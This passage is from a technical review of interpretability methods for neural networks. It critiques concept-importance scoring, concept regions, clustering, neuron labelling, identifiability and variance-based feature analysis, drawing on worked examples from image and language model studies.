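1. Label the images automatically. CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in one space, gives image i and word k the label Y(i,k), the cosine similarity between them.
2. Fit a vector for each word. Ridge regression finds the w that minimises ‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², where A holds the activations for each image at the end of the prompt and y holds the labels for that word. Scaled to length 1, w becomes the concept vector v.
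3. Compute the word's importance, ψ = average over images of ∇S(a) · v. This keeps the size of each derivative as well as its sign, which TCAV discards.
4. Repeat the procedure on resampled sets of images and test whether the mean importance differs from zero, at p < 0.05/K for K words. With 20,000 words the threshold is 0.0000025.

Images with low CLIP scores serve as negatives in place of a separate set, so the choice of images still affects the vector. The significance test is also weaker than its threshold suggests, because it compares each word's importance score with zero, whereas Nicolson and colleagues compared each concept with random vectors. Even a direction with no clear meaning can have a small, stable, non-zero importance, so a significant result shows that the score is repeatable but doesn't establish what the direction means.

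### Predicted importance and measured effect

Janizek and colleagues first tested VCR on drawings inspired by Elements, using eight pairs of features, such as red and green, square and circle, or left and right. For each pair, they trained OpenFlamingo-4B to label 400 images "positive" or "negative". One feature's correlation with the label was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the other feature had the opposite correlation. They resampled the training set ten times for each setting, which gave 800 VCR scores, each with a matching true effect.

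They measured the true effect on 200 new images in which all four combinations of the two features were equally common:

effect = average P("positive") with the feature − average P("positive") without it.

They therefore knew what each trained model did, not just what its training data would have rewarded. The overall correlation between VCR scores and measured effects was 0.53, so a linear fit explains about 28 percent of the variation. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for six pairs, but was not significantly positive for left/right and top/bottom.

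In two of the six successes, the pairs empty/filled and striped/solid, the expected words were not significantly important, so Janizek and colleagues chose "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" from the top-ranked words instead. These substitutes make sense for the drawings, but choosing them after seeing the ranking makes a good correlation easier to get. A simpler baseline, which only correlates CLIP's labels with the model's answers, also did slightly better than VCR, so this test can't show that looking inside the model is worth the effort.

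In a further test, Janizek and colleagues trained models on images in which the presence of one feature perfectly predicted a positive label, while a second feature appeared in 10 percent of positive and 90 percent of negative images. In the images used for the analysis, they reversed the second feature's correlation with the label, so that it appeared in 80 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives. Across 60 models, VCR gave the second feature the expected negative sign 92 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the baseline. This is good evidence that VCR reflects more than correlations in the images under analysis. However, the expected sign was based on the training data, and a model could have ignored the second feature because the first was enough to predict every label.

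### Ink, faces and wires

Janizek and colleagues then studied images of skin lesions. Adding worked examples to the prompt made OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct more accurate for darker skin and less accurate for lighter skin. VCR ranked "tattoo" or "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) among the top words for malignancy in every setting except lighter skin with examples. The images that best matched these words showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy.

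To test this, they drew four purple dots on generated pictures of skin and compared the model's output with and without the dots. The dots raised the log-probability of "malignant" for darker skin whether or not the model was given examples, and for lighter skin only when it was given none, as VCR had predicted. Matching all four settings is much stronger evidence than a high rank. But the generated skin had no lesions, and a dark round dot on bare skin may look like one. Testing dots in other colours, or ink beside real lesions, would help to show whether the model was responding to purple ink or to apparent lesions.

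In OpenFlamingo-4B, "neck", "collar" and "teeth" were associated with pictures of faces and "hair" with scalps, and all four lowered the predicted probability of malignancy. The model also assigned lower probabilities to generated pictures of faces and scalps than to plain skin. Janizek and colleagues conclude that the model might underestimate the risk of lesions on faces and scalps, but these pictures had no lesions either, so how much the background changes a diagnosis remains unknown.

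For chest X-rays, one of the top words for "abnormal" was "wiring", and its best-matching images showed pacemaker leads and other devices. The model could plausibly be using these devices as a shortcut, since sick patients often have them, but this is still a hypothesis. Janizek and colleagues report no intervention to test it. They also selected the images by CLIP's similarity scores, so the images show what CLIP associates with "wiring" and are little evidence of what the model's own direction responds to.

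### What carries over from synthetic images

Methods that fail on synthetic images may fail in similar ways on medical ones. VCR has trouble with left and right, which matters for features that depend on position, such as dark corners, dark borders and hospital markers at the edge of an X-ray. If VCR doesn't rank these features highly, that is weak evidence that the model ignores them. Researchers can also use the same procedure as on synthetic images, comparing scores with measured effects where these are known, then using the scores on real images to decide which interventions to try.

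The error rate does not carry over to medical images. The 92 percent figure is for the sign of a feature the experimenters had already chosen, in models they had trained on two features, so it can't be used to estimate how many top-ranked words name something the model doesn't use. If 20 of 20,000 words named something the model uses, a method that flagged 90 percent of them and 1 percent of the rest would flag 18 words correctly and about 200 wrongly. Only about 8 percent of the flagged words would be right. The real proportions for a medical model are unknown.

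The list of concepts does not carry over either, because it is complete only for the drawings. The ink turned up under "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae", and a person had to look at the pictures to recognise it. A shortcut that does not even loosely match any of the 20,000 words would not appear in the ranking.

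## Comparing human-defined concepts with clusters found in the network

Clustering groups the activations themselves, so unlike a ranking of words, it is not limited to concepts that somebody listed in advance. Researchers can then compare the clusters with human-defined concepts. *In Search of Meaning* made this comparison in a three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each layer, Bíla and Farkaš trained classifiers to detect four human-defined concepts, and others of the same kind to detect which of that layer's clusters an image belonged to. The clusters were easier to classify than the concepts, and average accuracy for both rose towards the output.

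Both results could also appear in a network that represents only which digit is in the image. They therefore don't show that the network has concepts of its own, or that it builds up both these and the human-defined concepts layer by layer.

### Regions and clusters

A linear probe assumes that a flat boundary separates activations for inputs with a concept from activations for inputs without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain why this assumption can fail even in a network that classifies perfectly. Suppose a layer places tigers, lions, zebras and cows at the corners of a square, in that order around the square. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so each animal is separable from the rest. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows, so "striped" corresponds to a region made up of two opposite corners rather than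 to a direction.

To find such regions, Crabbé and van der Schaar measure whether a point h in activation space lies closer to examples with the concept (positives) or without it (negatives). Their usual measure of closeness is

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²),

which is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number γ sets how fast it falls. The concept density at h is then

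ρ(h) = average κ(h, positives) − average κ(h, negatives).

The concept activation region (CAR) is where ρ is above zero, meaning that positives are denser than negatives. Suppose a layer has a single unit and γ is 1, with positives at activations 0 and 4 and negatives at 2 and 6. No threshold separates the two groups, but ρ is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 at h = 4 and −0.48 at h = 2, so the CAR correctly includes the first point and excludes the second. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which uses a weighted sum over the examples near the boundary and is faster to evaluate. They trained each classifier on 200 positive and 200 negative images.

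Bíla and Farkaš found their clusters by hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which works as follows:

1. Treat each image's activations as a cluster with one member.
2. Compute the distance between every two clusters, for example the average distance between their members.
3. Merge the two closest clusters.
4. Repeat until the closest clusters are further apart than a chosen cutoff.

With activations of 1, 2, 6, 7 and 15, the method merges 1 with 2 and 6 with 7, both at distance 1. On average, the two pairs are 5 apart and 15 is 11 away from the other four points. A cutoff of 3 therefore leaves three clusters and a cutoff of 6 leaves two. Bíla and Farkaš did not fix the number of clusters in advance, but the number always depends on some stopping rule. They then trained a CAR classifier for each cluster.

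### Clusters in noise

Clustering groups nearby points, and a CAR classifier detects whether a point is near other members of its group. The classifier is therefore almost guaranteed to be highly accurate on clusters, even when they don't reflect any real structure.

Suppose we draw 500 numbers at random between 0 and 1, and a clustering algorithm splits them into two groups at 0.46. We then train a classifier to predict the group, using 400 of the numbers for training and the other 100 for testing. It can misclassify only test numbers between the highest training number in the lower group and the lowest in the upper group. That gap covers about 0.5 percent of the range on average, so the accuracy will be about 99.5 percent or higher. If we label the same numbers by flipping a coin, the accuracy will be about 50 percent. The cluster labels are much easier to predict, although neither set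 of labels means anything.

The advantage is probably smaller in a real layer, because it has many units and clusters in high-dimensional noise have more irregular borders. The size of the reduction depends on the layer and would have to be measured.

Bíla and Farkaš recognise the problem. They attribute the higher accuracy to the members of a cluster lying close together, whereas the examples of a concept may be scattered, and the experiment tests whether they are. But in a poster abstract, *Contrasting Human and Emergent Concepts in Image Classifiers* (Farkaš and Bila, 2025), they also interpret the result as a sign that clusters may capture patterns beyond human labels. This may be true, but the accuracy is not evidence for it, because clusters found in noise would score well too.

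### The digit already fixes the concept

The rising accuracy for human-defined concepts has a different problem. Crabbé and van der Schaar had used four concepts for MNIST: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. Bíla and Farkaš took over their method and probably their concepts too. Crabbé and van der Schaar labelled digits, not individual images:

| Concept | Digits that have it |
|---|---|
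| Loop | 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 |
| Vertical line | 1, 4, 7 |
| Curvature | 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 |

Every 2 counts as having a loop, even when the writer didn't draw one. Vertical line and curvature are exact opposites, so reversing the outputs of a classifier for one gives a classifier for the other.

With labels like these, a classifier can detect "loop" by recognising the digit and looking up the answer. Suppose a layer lets it recognise the digit with probability q, and that all wrong digits are equally likely. Four of the nine wrong digits have the same label for "loop" as the right one, so the accuracy for "loop" is

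q + (1 − q) × 4/9.

This gives 83 percent when q is 0.7, 94 percent when q is 0.9 and 99 percent when q is 0.99. Networks trained to recognise digits make the digits easier to tell apart with each layer, so the accuracy for "loop" would rise even if no layer computed anything about loops. Clusters would also become easier to classify as the digits move apart. Bíla and Farkaš give a similar explanation, linking the rise to the gradual untangling of the classes. If they are right, the rise is only weak evidence that the network represents loops as such.

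One of Crabbé and van der Schaar's main results has the same weakness. For each class, they computed the share of images that fall inside a concept's region. On MNIST, this score had a correlation of 1.00 with the true share of images that have the concept, compared with 0.60 for TCAV. But the true share for any digit is 0 or 1. If the layer separates the digits and the classifier is flexible enough to group them in any way, a correlation of 1.00 follows automatically, so the test can't distinguish a concept from a list of digits. They deliberately chose concepts with a clear link to the classes because they could then expect them to be useful to the network.

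### Controls that would settle it

To test the clusters, one can generate random points with the same mean and covariance as the layer's activations, then cluster and classify them in the same way. Only accuracy above this baseline would be evidence of structure. One can also find clusters in one network and try to detect them from the activations of another, trained from a different random start. Images that are close together in the first network need not be close in the second. Both networks would separate the digits, so this test would work best within a single digit. If clusters of 7s can be detected in the second network, one can check whether they differ in slant, thickness or the presence of a crossbar, which the digit labels don't record.

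Invented concepts are a good comparison for human-defined ones. "Loop" is one of 126 ways to divide the ten digits into two groups of five. If classifiers do no better on loops than on the other 125 divisions, the layer represents loops no better than arbitrary groups of digits. Crabbé and van der Schaar's significance test doesn't address this, because it compares each classifier with classifiers trained on labels shuffled image by image. That shuffling breaks the link between concept and digit, so a layer that separates digits would pass the test whether or not it represents loops better than other groups.

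An untrained network is another useful baseline, as it was for the sentiment probes on BERT. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 patients. They found that classifiers could read the cancer's grade from the network's activations with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, and concluded that the network had rediscovered the grading system. However, doctors compute the grade from two Gleason scores, which were among the network's inputs. A layer with random weights might preserve enough information about these scores for a classifier to do nearly as well.

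Drawn images would give the clearest answer. A program could draw figures in which a loop, a vertical bar and a curved stroke are each present or absent independently, giving eight equally common kinds of figure. Researchers could then train one network to report only whether there is a loop, and another to report only whether there is a bar. If rising accuracy reflects class separation, the accuracy for "loop" should rise through the layers of the loop network and stay flat or fall in the bar network. If it rises in both, the bar network makes loops easier to read even though its task doesn't require them, which would be much better evidence of a concept. Elements can't provide this contrast as it stands, because every colour, shape and texture in it matters for some class.

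### Proposing a label and confirming it on new images

One problem with the cluster experiment is that the same closeness both defines the groups and makes them easy to detect. Concept induction, a method for labelling single neurons, separates the two steps by proposing a label from one set of images and testing it on another. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the 64 neurons of a late layer in a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets.

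For each neuron, they took the images that activated it to at least 80 percent of its maximum as positives, and those that activated it to at most 20 percent as negatives. People had already listed the objects in every image. A program then searched a hierarchy of about two million categories, derived from Wikipedia, for a label that fits the positives and not the negatives. Its score is

coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that do not fit) / (all positives and negatives).

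To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched for it on Google Images and ran the new pictures through the network. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80 percent of the pictures activated the neuron.

Fourteen neurons never activated. All 50 labels proposed for the others had a coverage of at least 0.96, but tests with new pictures confirmed only 20. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its new pictures activated the neuron. A wrong label can have high coverage because negatives usually far outnumber positives. With 5 positives and 995 negatives, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.995.

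Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with another network and another collection of scenes, SUN2012, and confirmed 32 of 64 labels. In a statistical test on a fifth of the new pictures, which they had set aside, 29 of the 32 neurons activated significantly more strongly for pictures of their label than for pictures collected for other labels. Five of the 32 labels fell below 80 percent on these pictures, which is unsurprising because several had only just passed and there were so few pictures per label.

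A neuron with a confirmed label can also respond to many other things, so confirmation is weak evidence that the concept is present whenever the neuron is active. Pictures of fences activated the "fence" neuron 99 percent of the time, but so did 78 percent of the pictures collected for other labels. The "crosswalk" neuron was activated by 81 percent of crosswalk pictures and 23 percent of the others. If one picture in ten shows the concept, a picture that activates the "crosswalk" neuron has about a 28 percent chance of showing a crosswalk, and a picture that activates the "fence" neuron has about a 12 percent chance of showing a fence.

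Very weak responses also seem to count as activation. One "skyscraper" neuron responded to about half the pictures collected for other labels, but its median activation was 0.05 for those pictures and 2.91 for skyscrapers. It is therefore much more selective than one would think from the percentages alone. A stricter threshold would probably confirm fewer labels, but those labels would be stronger evidence of what the neurons detect.

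Concepts can still be confused with classes when neurons are tested on new pictures. Six of the 32 confirmed neurons have the label "snowy mountain", which is one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. Others have the labels "toilet", "toilet tissue" and "bidet". Most pictures of bidets show bathrooms, so a neuron that detects bathrooms would pass the test for "bidet". Telling the two apart would require pictures of bathrooms without bidets and of bidets outside bathrooms, such as in a warehouse.

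### When discovery has a unique answer

Even a well-confirmed grouping might be one of many that fit equally well. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, work out when unsupervised discovery has only one answer. They assume that K hidden properties, or components, generate each image. Their values form a list z, and the layer stores them as e = Dz, where D is an unknown matrix that one can invert. A discovery method produces a matrix M, whose rows are the concept directions it found. It succeeds if

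Me = PSz for all z,

where S rescales the components and P changes their order. Each recovered number then tracks exactly one component. Without further assumptions, any invertible M describes the activations equally well.

Principal component analysis looks for uncorrelated directions at right angles to each other. It finds the components if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and are stored at right angles, which Leemann and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Independent component analysis (ICA) does not need right angles, but it requires the components to be statistically independent, with at most one having a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. This limit exists because two Gaussian components with the same variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes cannot be identified. If both components are uniform instead, the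 points fill a square whose sides show the directions of the axes.

Real concepts are often correlated, so Leemann and colleagues propose two criteria that use the pixels instead of the distribution of z. Under the disjoint mechanism criterion, a small change to one component alters pixels that no other component alters in the same image. The method then searches for concept directions whose gradients fall on separate parts of the image.

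The independent mechanism criterion is looser because it lets components alter the same pixels as long as their patterns of change are at right angles. In an image of two pixels, one component might brighten both, with the pattern (1, 1), and another might brighten one and darken the other, with the pattern (1, −1). These patterns are at right angles because their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The criterion also requires the relative strength of the effects to differ between at least two images. Otherwise, dividing the sky into left and right halves and dividing it into upper and lower halves would both satisfy the criterion.

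Both criteria guarantee a unique answer only if the network ignores changes to the image that no component could produce. Leemann and colleagues checked this on two sets of drawn images, using encoders that they calculated to meet the conditions:

- FourBars shows three bars that change brightness and one that moves up and down. Each bar alters its own pixels, but the strengths of the effects never differ. The disjoint criterion recovered the components perfectly and the independent one did not.
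- ColorBar shows a single bar that changes colour, width and height in the image. The changes share pixels but are at right angles. Here only the independent criterion worked.

Results with trained networks were more modest. Leemann and colleagues used Shapes3D, a set of drawn 3D scenes with six components, and introduced correlations between pairs of components. They scored recovery from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each discovered concept predicts exactly one component and vice versa. The disjoint criterion scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair. Its largest improvement over the autoencoder's own units was from 0.50 to 0.64.

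In a network trained to classify the scenes, ICA scored 0.65 without correlations and the disjoint criterion scored 0.37. Under a fairly strong correlation, ICA scored 0.31 and the disjoint criterion scored 0.39, which is still far from recovering the components. One likely reason is that the classes depended on only four of the six components, so training did little to preserve the other two, and the theorems apply only when the layer stores all six.

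The handwritten digits meet none of these conditions. Loop and curvature are correlated, which rules out ICA, and they are properties of the same ink, which rules out the disjoint criterion. The independent criterion needs components that vary smoothly, but a digit either has a loop or doesn't. So another clustering method or cutoff might yield different but equally good clusters.

### Human concepts as a partial reference

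If the activations alone don't determine a unique answer, human concepts might help to choose among the candidates. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) uses human concepts to judge sparse autoencoders by comparing them with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts labelled concepts and then classifies the image from those. The bottleneck model has one direction for each labelled concept, just as a sparse autoencoder has one for each latent.

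Both kinds of model build activations by adding up directions with weights of zero or more. The points they can reach this way form a cone. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can produce (1, 1) but not (1, −1). Rocchi and colleagues measure coverage, which is how much of each supervised direction can be rebuilt from a few latents. They also compute R², the share of the variation in the supervised concept scores that a linear formula can predict from the latents.

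As a check, they compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones that had random weights. The figures for ResNet-50, on photographs of birds (CUB) and on ImageNet, were:

| Measure | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Coverage, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| R², birds | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| R², ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.32 |

The random autoencoders had much higher coverage, in good part because random directions spread out everywhere, while training concentrates them where the activations lie. With four random directions in a plane, there is a 50% chance that every point can be written as a sum of those directions with positive weights. The same is true in any space with twice as many random directions as dimensions, which is the ratio Rocchi and colleagues used.

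The R² of 0.96 for birds also overstates the agreement between supervised and unsupervised concepts, because random latents reach 0.85 and only the difference of 0.11 is due to training. On ImageNet, the difference is 0.39, which is better evidence that the trained latents carry information related to the human concepts. Even there, the formula may combine many latents to predict one concept, so a high R² does not mean that any single latent corresponds to that concept.

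Rocchi and colleagues recommend reading all their measures together, and they describe the human concepts as a partial reference, not ground truth. But when they compare six types of autoencoder, they favour two partly for their high coverage. This was about 0.73 for birds with ResNet-50, while a random autoencoder had 0.65. The two types also have the highest R², so the choice may still be right. Another type, based on matching pursuit, had an R² of 0.69 after training, lower than the random autoencoder's 0.85. The random autoencoder was of a different type, so this comparison is not exact. Ranking the types would require an untrained baseline for each.

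## Networks trained to compute an easy and a hard feature

The reconstruction score of a sparse autoencoder depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. A concept that causes little variation would hardly affect the score, even if the network relies on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, created such concepts on purpose. They trained networks to compute several concepts, which they call features, and measured how strongly each one appeared in the activations.

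The simplest network receives 32 binary inputs (the paper's appendix gives 64) and has two outputs. The easy output copies one input bit. The hard output is the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The remaining inputs are noise. Parity is hard because any three of the four bits carry no information about it, so a network can't approximate it by adding up evidence from single bits.

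The two features are statistically independent, and the trained networks computed both perfectly on new inputs. Each output is a thresholded weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so a linear probe must be able to decode both features from that layer. A method that finds no trace of parity there has therefore missed it.

### Variance explained

Lampinen and colleagues measured the strength of a feature by how well its value predicts the activations. Let φ(x) be the activations for input x and f(x) the feature's value, both measured from their averages, and let W be the best linear predictor of φ from f. The variance explained is

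R² = 1 − (average of ‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(x)‖²).

A probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the feature from the activations, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose a layer has two units, one that is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature and one that is +1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90 percent of the variance and the hard feature 10 percent, but a probe would predict both without error.

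In *Representation biases*, a follow-up addressed mainly to neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the trained networks' last hidden layer, while the hard feature explained only about 5 percent. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, but the share of variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning parity.

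A linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy, so training added little to the feature's readability. The trained network certainly uses the feature, however. Comparison with an untrained network was useful for the sentiment probes on BERT, but it would be misleading here as a test of use.

### Why the easy feature dominates

The order in which the network learns the features explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on parity first and added the easy feature later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

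Another part of the explanation is that a network can represent a hard feature in more ways. It can compute whether exactly one of two bits is on by combining "at least one" with "not both", or by combining "only the first" with "only the second". These methods produce different activation patterns. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four parity bits its own label, so that any function of those bits counted towards the hard feature. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together, but disappeared when it had learned parity first. This way of counting favours the hard feature because it includes any information about the four bits, even if the network doesn't need it for parity. It also requires knowing in advance which bits matter.

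More basically, variance is an unreliable measure of importance because rescaling a unit can change its variance without changing what the network computes. In the invented layer above, shrinking the easy unit's values from ±3 to ±0.3 and making its outgoing weight ten times larger leaves every output the same, but reduces the easy feature's share of the variance from 90 to 8 percent. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this freedom in two-layer linear networks and finds that two networks can have similar functions and different representations, or different functions and similar representations. The freedom shrinks if the network has to tolerate noise in its weights. The easy feature's consistent advantage also shows that training favours some of the possible representations over others.

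### Frequency, position and architecture

Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on two easy and two hard features that differed in frequency. One feature of each kind was present in 50 percent of inputs and the other in 10 percent. The rarer features explained less variance, even though the networks computed all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because these receive more updates. But some of the difference probably arises because variance itself depends on frequency. A feature that is present in a share p of inputs and always shifts the activations by the same vector d contributes a variance of p(1 − p)‖d‖². That is 0.25‖d‖² for the common feature and 0.09‖d‖² for the rare one, so the rare feature would explain only 36 percent as much even if the network represented both in the same way.

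They also tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These had an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answers one at a time. The networks read strings of letters and reported eight features in an order that varied between training runs. Features reported earlier generally explained more variance in the decoder, but position had little effect in the encoder. In networks trained on English sentences from a simple grammar, a noun's identity explained much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. A likely reason is that identity has more possible values.

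The tests on images show that it is hard to predict which feature will dominate. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, shape and texture of a single object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance, as expected, since a single pixel is enough to identify it. In ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, shape explained the most, although these networks too learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained two further objects and each property had only two labels, the ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. With some training algorithms, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could also reverse the usual gap in the small networks. So one can't correct for the bias by assuming that simple features are always overrepresented by a fixed factor.

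*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Bethune and colleagues, 2024) found a broadly similar preference for simple features in a network trained on ImageNet photographs. It measured the complexity of more than 10,000 features and found that complex ones tended to emerge later in training and to matter less for the network's decisions. This is weaker evidence for a gap between strength and importance, because nobody had fixed the importance of those features in advance. Simple features may dominate such a network partly because they are more useful.

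### Which methods miss parity

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. In a plot of the first two components, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and parity had no visible effect. Lampinen and colleagues then kept only the top components of one network's activations and computed the network's outputs from those. With two components, the easy output was still perfect, but the parity output was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, the easy output was damaged first.

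In plots of this small network, parity separated along a fairly early principal component. It was the third when the network computed one easy feature, and the fourth, fifth and sixth when it computed two, three and four. In a network that computes thousands of features, a hard one could separate along a much later component. t-SNE, a plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together, showed parity more clearly than PCA, but the pattern was difficult to see without labels once there were four easy features.

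Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks by measuring the distance between each network's activations for every pair of inputs, then correlating the two sets of distances. By this measure, two networks that computed parity features could appear less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Replacing the usual distance with one based on cosine similarity, which is less directly tied to variance, gave much the same result.

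Supervised methods do better because they are trained on labels for the feature of interest, but they can inherit the bias when the labels are ambiguous. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well, then tested them on data in which only one feature predicted the label. The more predictive the two features were, the more the classifiers relied on the easy one. Similarly, a probe trained to distinguish red triangles from blue circles would probably rely more on whichever property the network represents more strongly, color or shape, even if the researcher named the probe after the other.

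### Steering along each feature

To check whether the network used these representations, Lampinen and colleagues intervened on the activations of one trained network. For each feature, they subtracted the activations predicted when the feature is absent from those predicted when it is present, then added positive or negative multiples of this difference to the activations for every test input. Steering along the easy direction could flip every easy answer without changing any parity answer. Steering along the parity direction could flip every parity answer, and it changed easy answers only when the multiples were extremely large.

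Parity needed smaller pushes than the easy feature, as expected from its smaller variance. In the invented layer, moving the easy unit from +3 past zero takes a push of more than 3, while the hard unit needs a push of just over 1. A small change to the activations can therefore change the output a lot.

This is good evidence that each direction affects the outputs it should and no others. It doesn't show that steering can discover parity, because Lampinen and colleagues needed the parity labels to compute the direction. Researchers often use PCA, clustering or regression to choose what to steer, so the biases of those methods affect which directions they test. A strong push along one direction can also hide the contribution of another, much as deleting one of two redundant units hides its role.

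### When several methods find nothing

Unsupervised methods are more alike than their names suggest. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats PCA, k-means clustering and non-negative matrix factorisation as versions of one problem. Each approximates the matrix of activations as

A ≈ ZD,

where the rows of D are concept directions and Z records how much of each direction every input uses. Rocchi and colleagues extend the point to most unsupervised concept extraction, including sparse autoencoders, and note that the methods differ only in their constraints. K-means allows one direction per input, for example, while PCA allows all of them.

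If the methods also minimise squared error, they all favour high-variance features. In the invented layer, where the easy feature is encoded as ±3 and parity as ±1, PCA with one component, k-means with two clusters and an autoencoder with one latent would all recover the easy feature, because missing it adds an average squared error of 9 and missing parity adds only 1. RSA would mostly reflect the easy feature too, since inputs that differ only in that feature are 6 apart and inputs that differ only in parity are 2 apart. PCA with more components and k-means with more clusters could recover both features, but in a real network nobody knows how many are needed.

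So if all these methods find the easy feature, it is probably present, but if none of them finds parity, that is only weak evidence that parity is absent. Suppose a hard feature is as likely to be present as not, and each method misses it 90 percent of the time when it is present and correctly finds nothing 95 percent of the time when it is absent. One negative result then raises the probability of absence from 50 to only 51 percent. Three negative results raise it to 54 percent if the methods' errors are independent, and to less if they share errors. For a strongly represented feature that a method misses only 5 percent of the time, a single negative result would raise the probability of absence to 95 percent.

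### Evidence from language models

The problem can be much larger in pretrained language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is a few extremely large activations, which appear at a few positions in the text and can be largely independent of what it says. If this component holds a share w of the variance and an autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

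unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share outside the component.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of all the variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the first component.

Deleting latents did not provide an independent check on reconstruction, because the same dominant direction distorted both. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in an autoencoder trained from another random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Many sets of latents can add up to the dominant direction while their other parts cancel out, and deleting one latent disrupts that cancellation.

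When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back to the output, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 latents in the affected models recurred in other runs. The two Gemma models, in which the component was least dominant, had not shown the problem.

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the top principal components in six blocks of GPT-2 and measured perplexity, a score for next-word prediction in which lower is better:

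| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 16 samples of text and errors may build up from block to block. Massive activations probably explain part of the damage. Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 97 percent of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2. If the figure was similar here, keeping 99 percent of the total variance would still lose about a third of the variance outside that component.

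Low variance does not show that a feature is important either. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about invented names, one set after another. A linear probe distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, including names not used to train it, although the two groups overlapped substantially when plotted. Its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled its labels or used a model without the fine-tuning. After further training, the model could output which set a name came from with about 80 percent accuracy, so the information was accessible. But the original task did not require this information, so it may have been an unused by-product of training.

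### Searching for what the methods missed

Rescaling every direction to have equal variance would not solve the problem. Noise would then count as much as parity, even though at most two directions in the last layer of the simple network can affect the outputs. Lampinen and colleagues recommend studying a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then asking which representations cause each part of it.

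In the experiment with the top components, someone who tested only the easy output would conclude that two components explain the network, because that output remained perfect. Testing the parity output as well would reveal that something was missing, even before anyone knew where to find it. One can test any explanation of a layer the same way, by replacing the activations with what the explanation can reconstruct and checking which outputs change.

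Nobody has a complete list of outputs to test for a language model. An average score such as perplexity might hardly change if the explanation left out something the model needs for only one text in ten thousand.

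## Networks whose computation is known or can be searched exhaustively

Lampinen and colleagues knew from the outputs that their networks computed parity, but not how they computed it. It is less certain what a network trained on labelled shapes computes, since it may not use shape at all. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on shapes and dinosaurs pasted onto textured backgrounds, then applied feature attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributes to the output. When every object appeared equally often on every background, these methods assigned the object about 95 percent of the importance in a convolutional network. When some objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, the figure fell to about 50 percent, because the network had learned to use the background.

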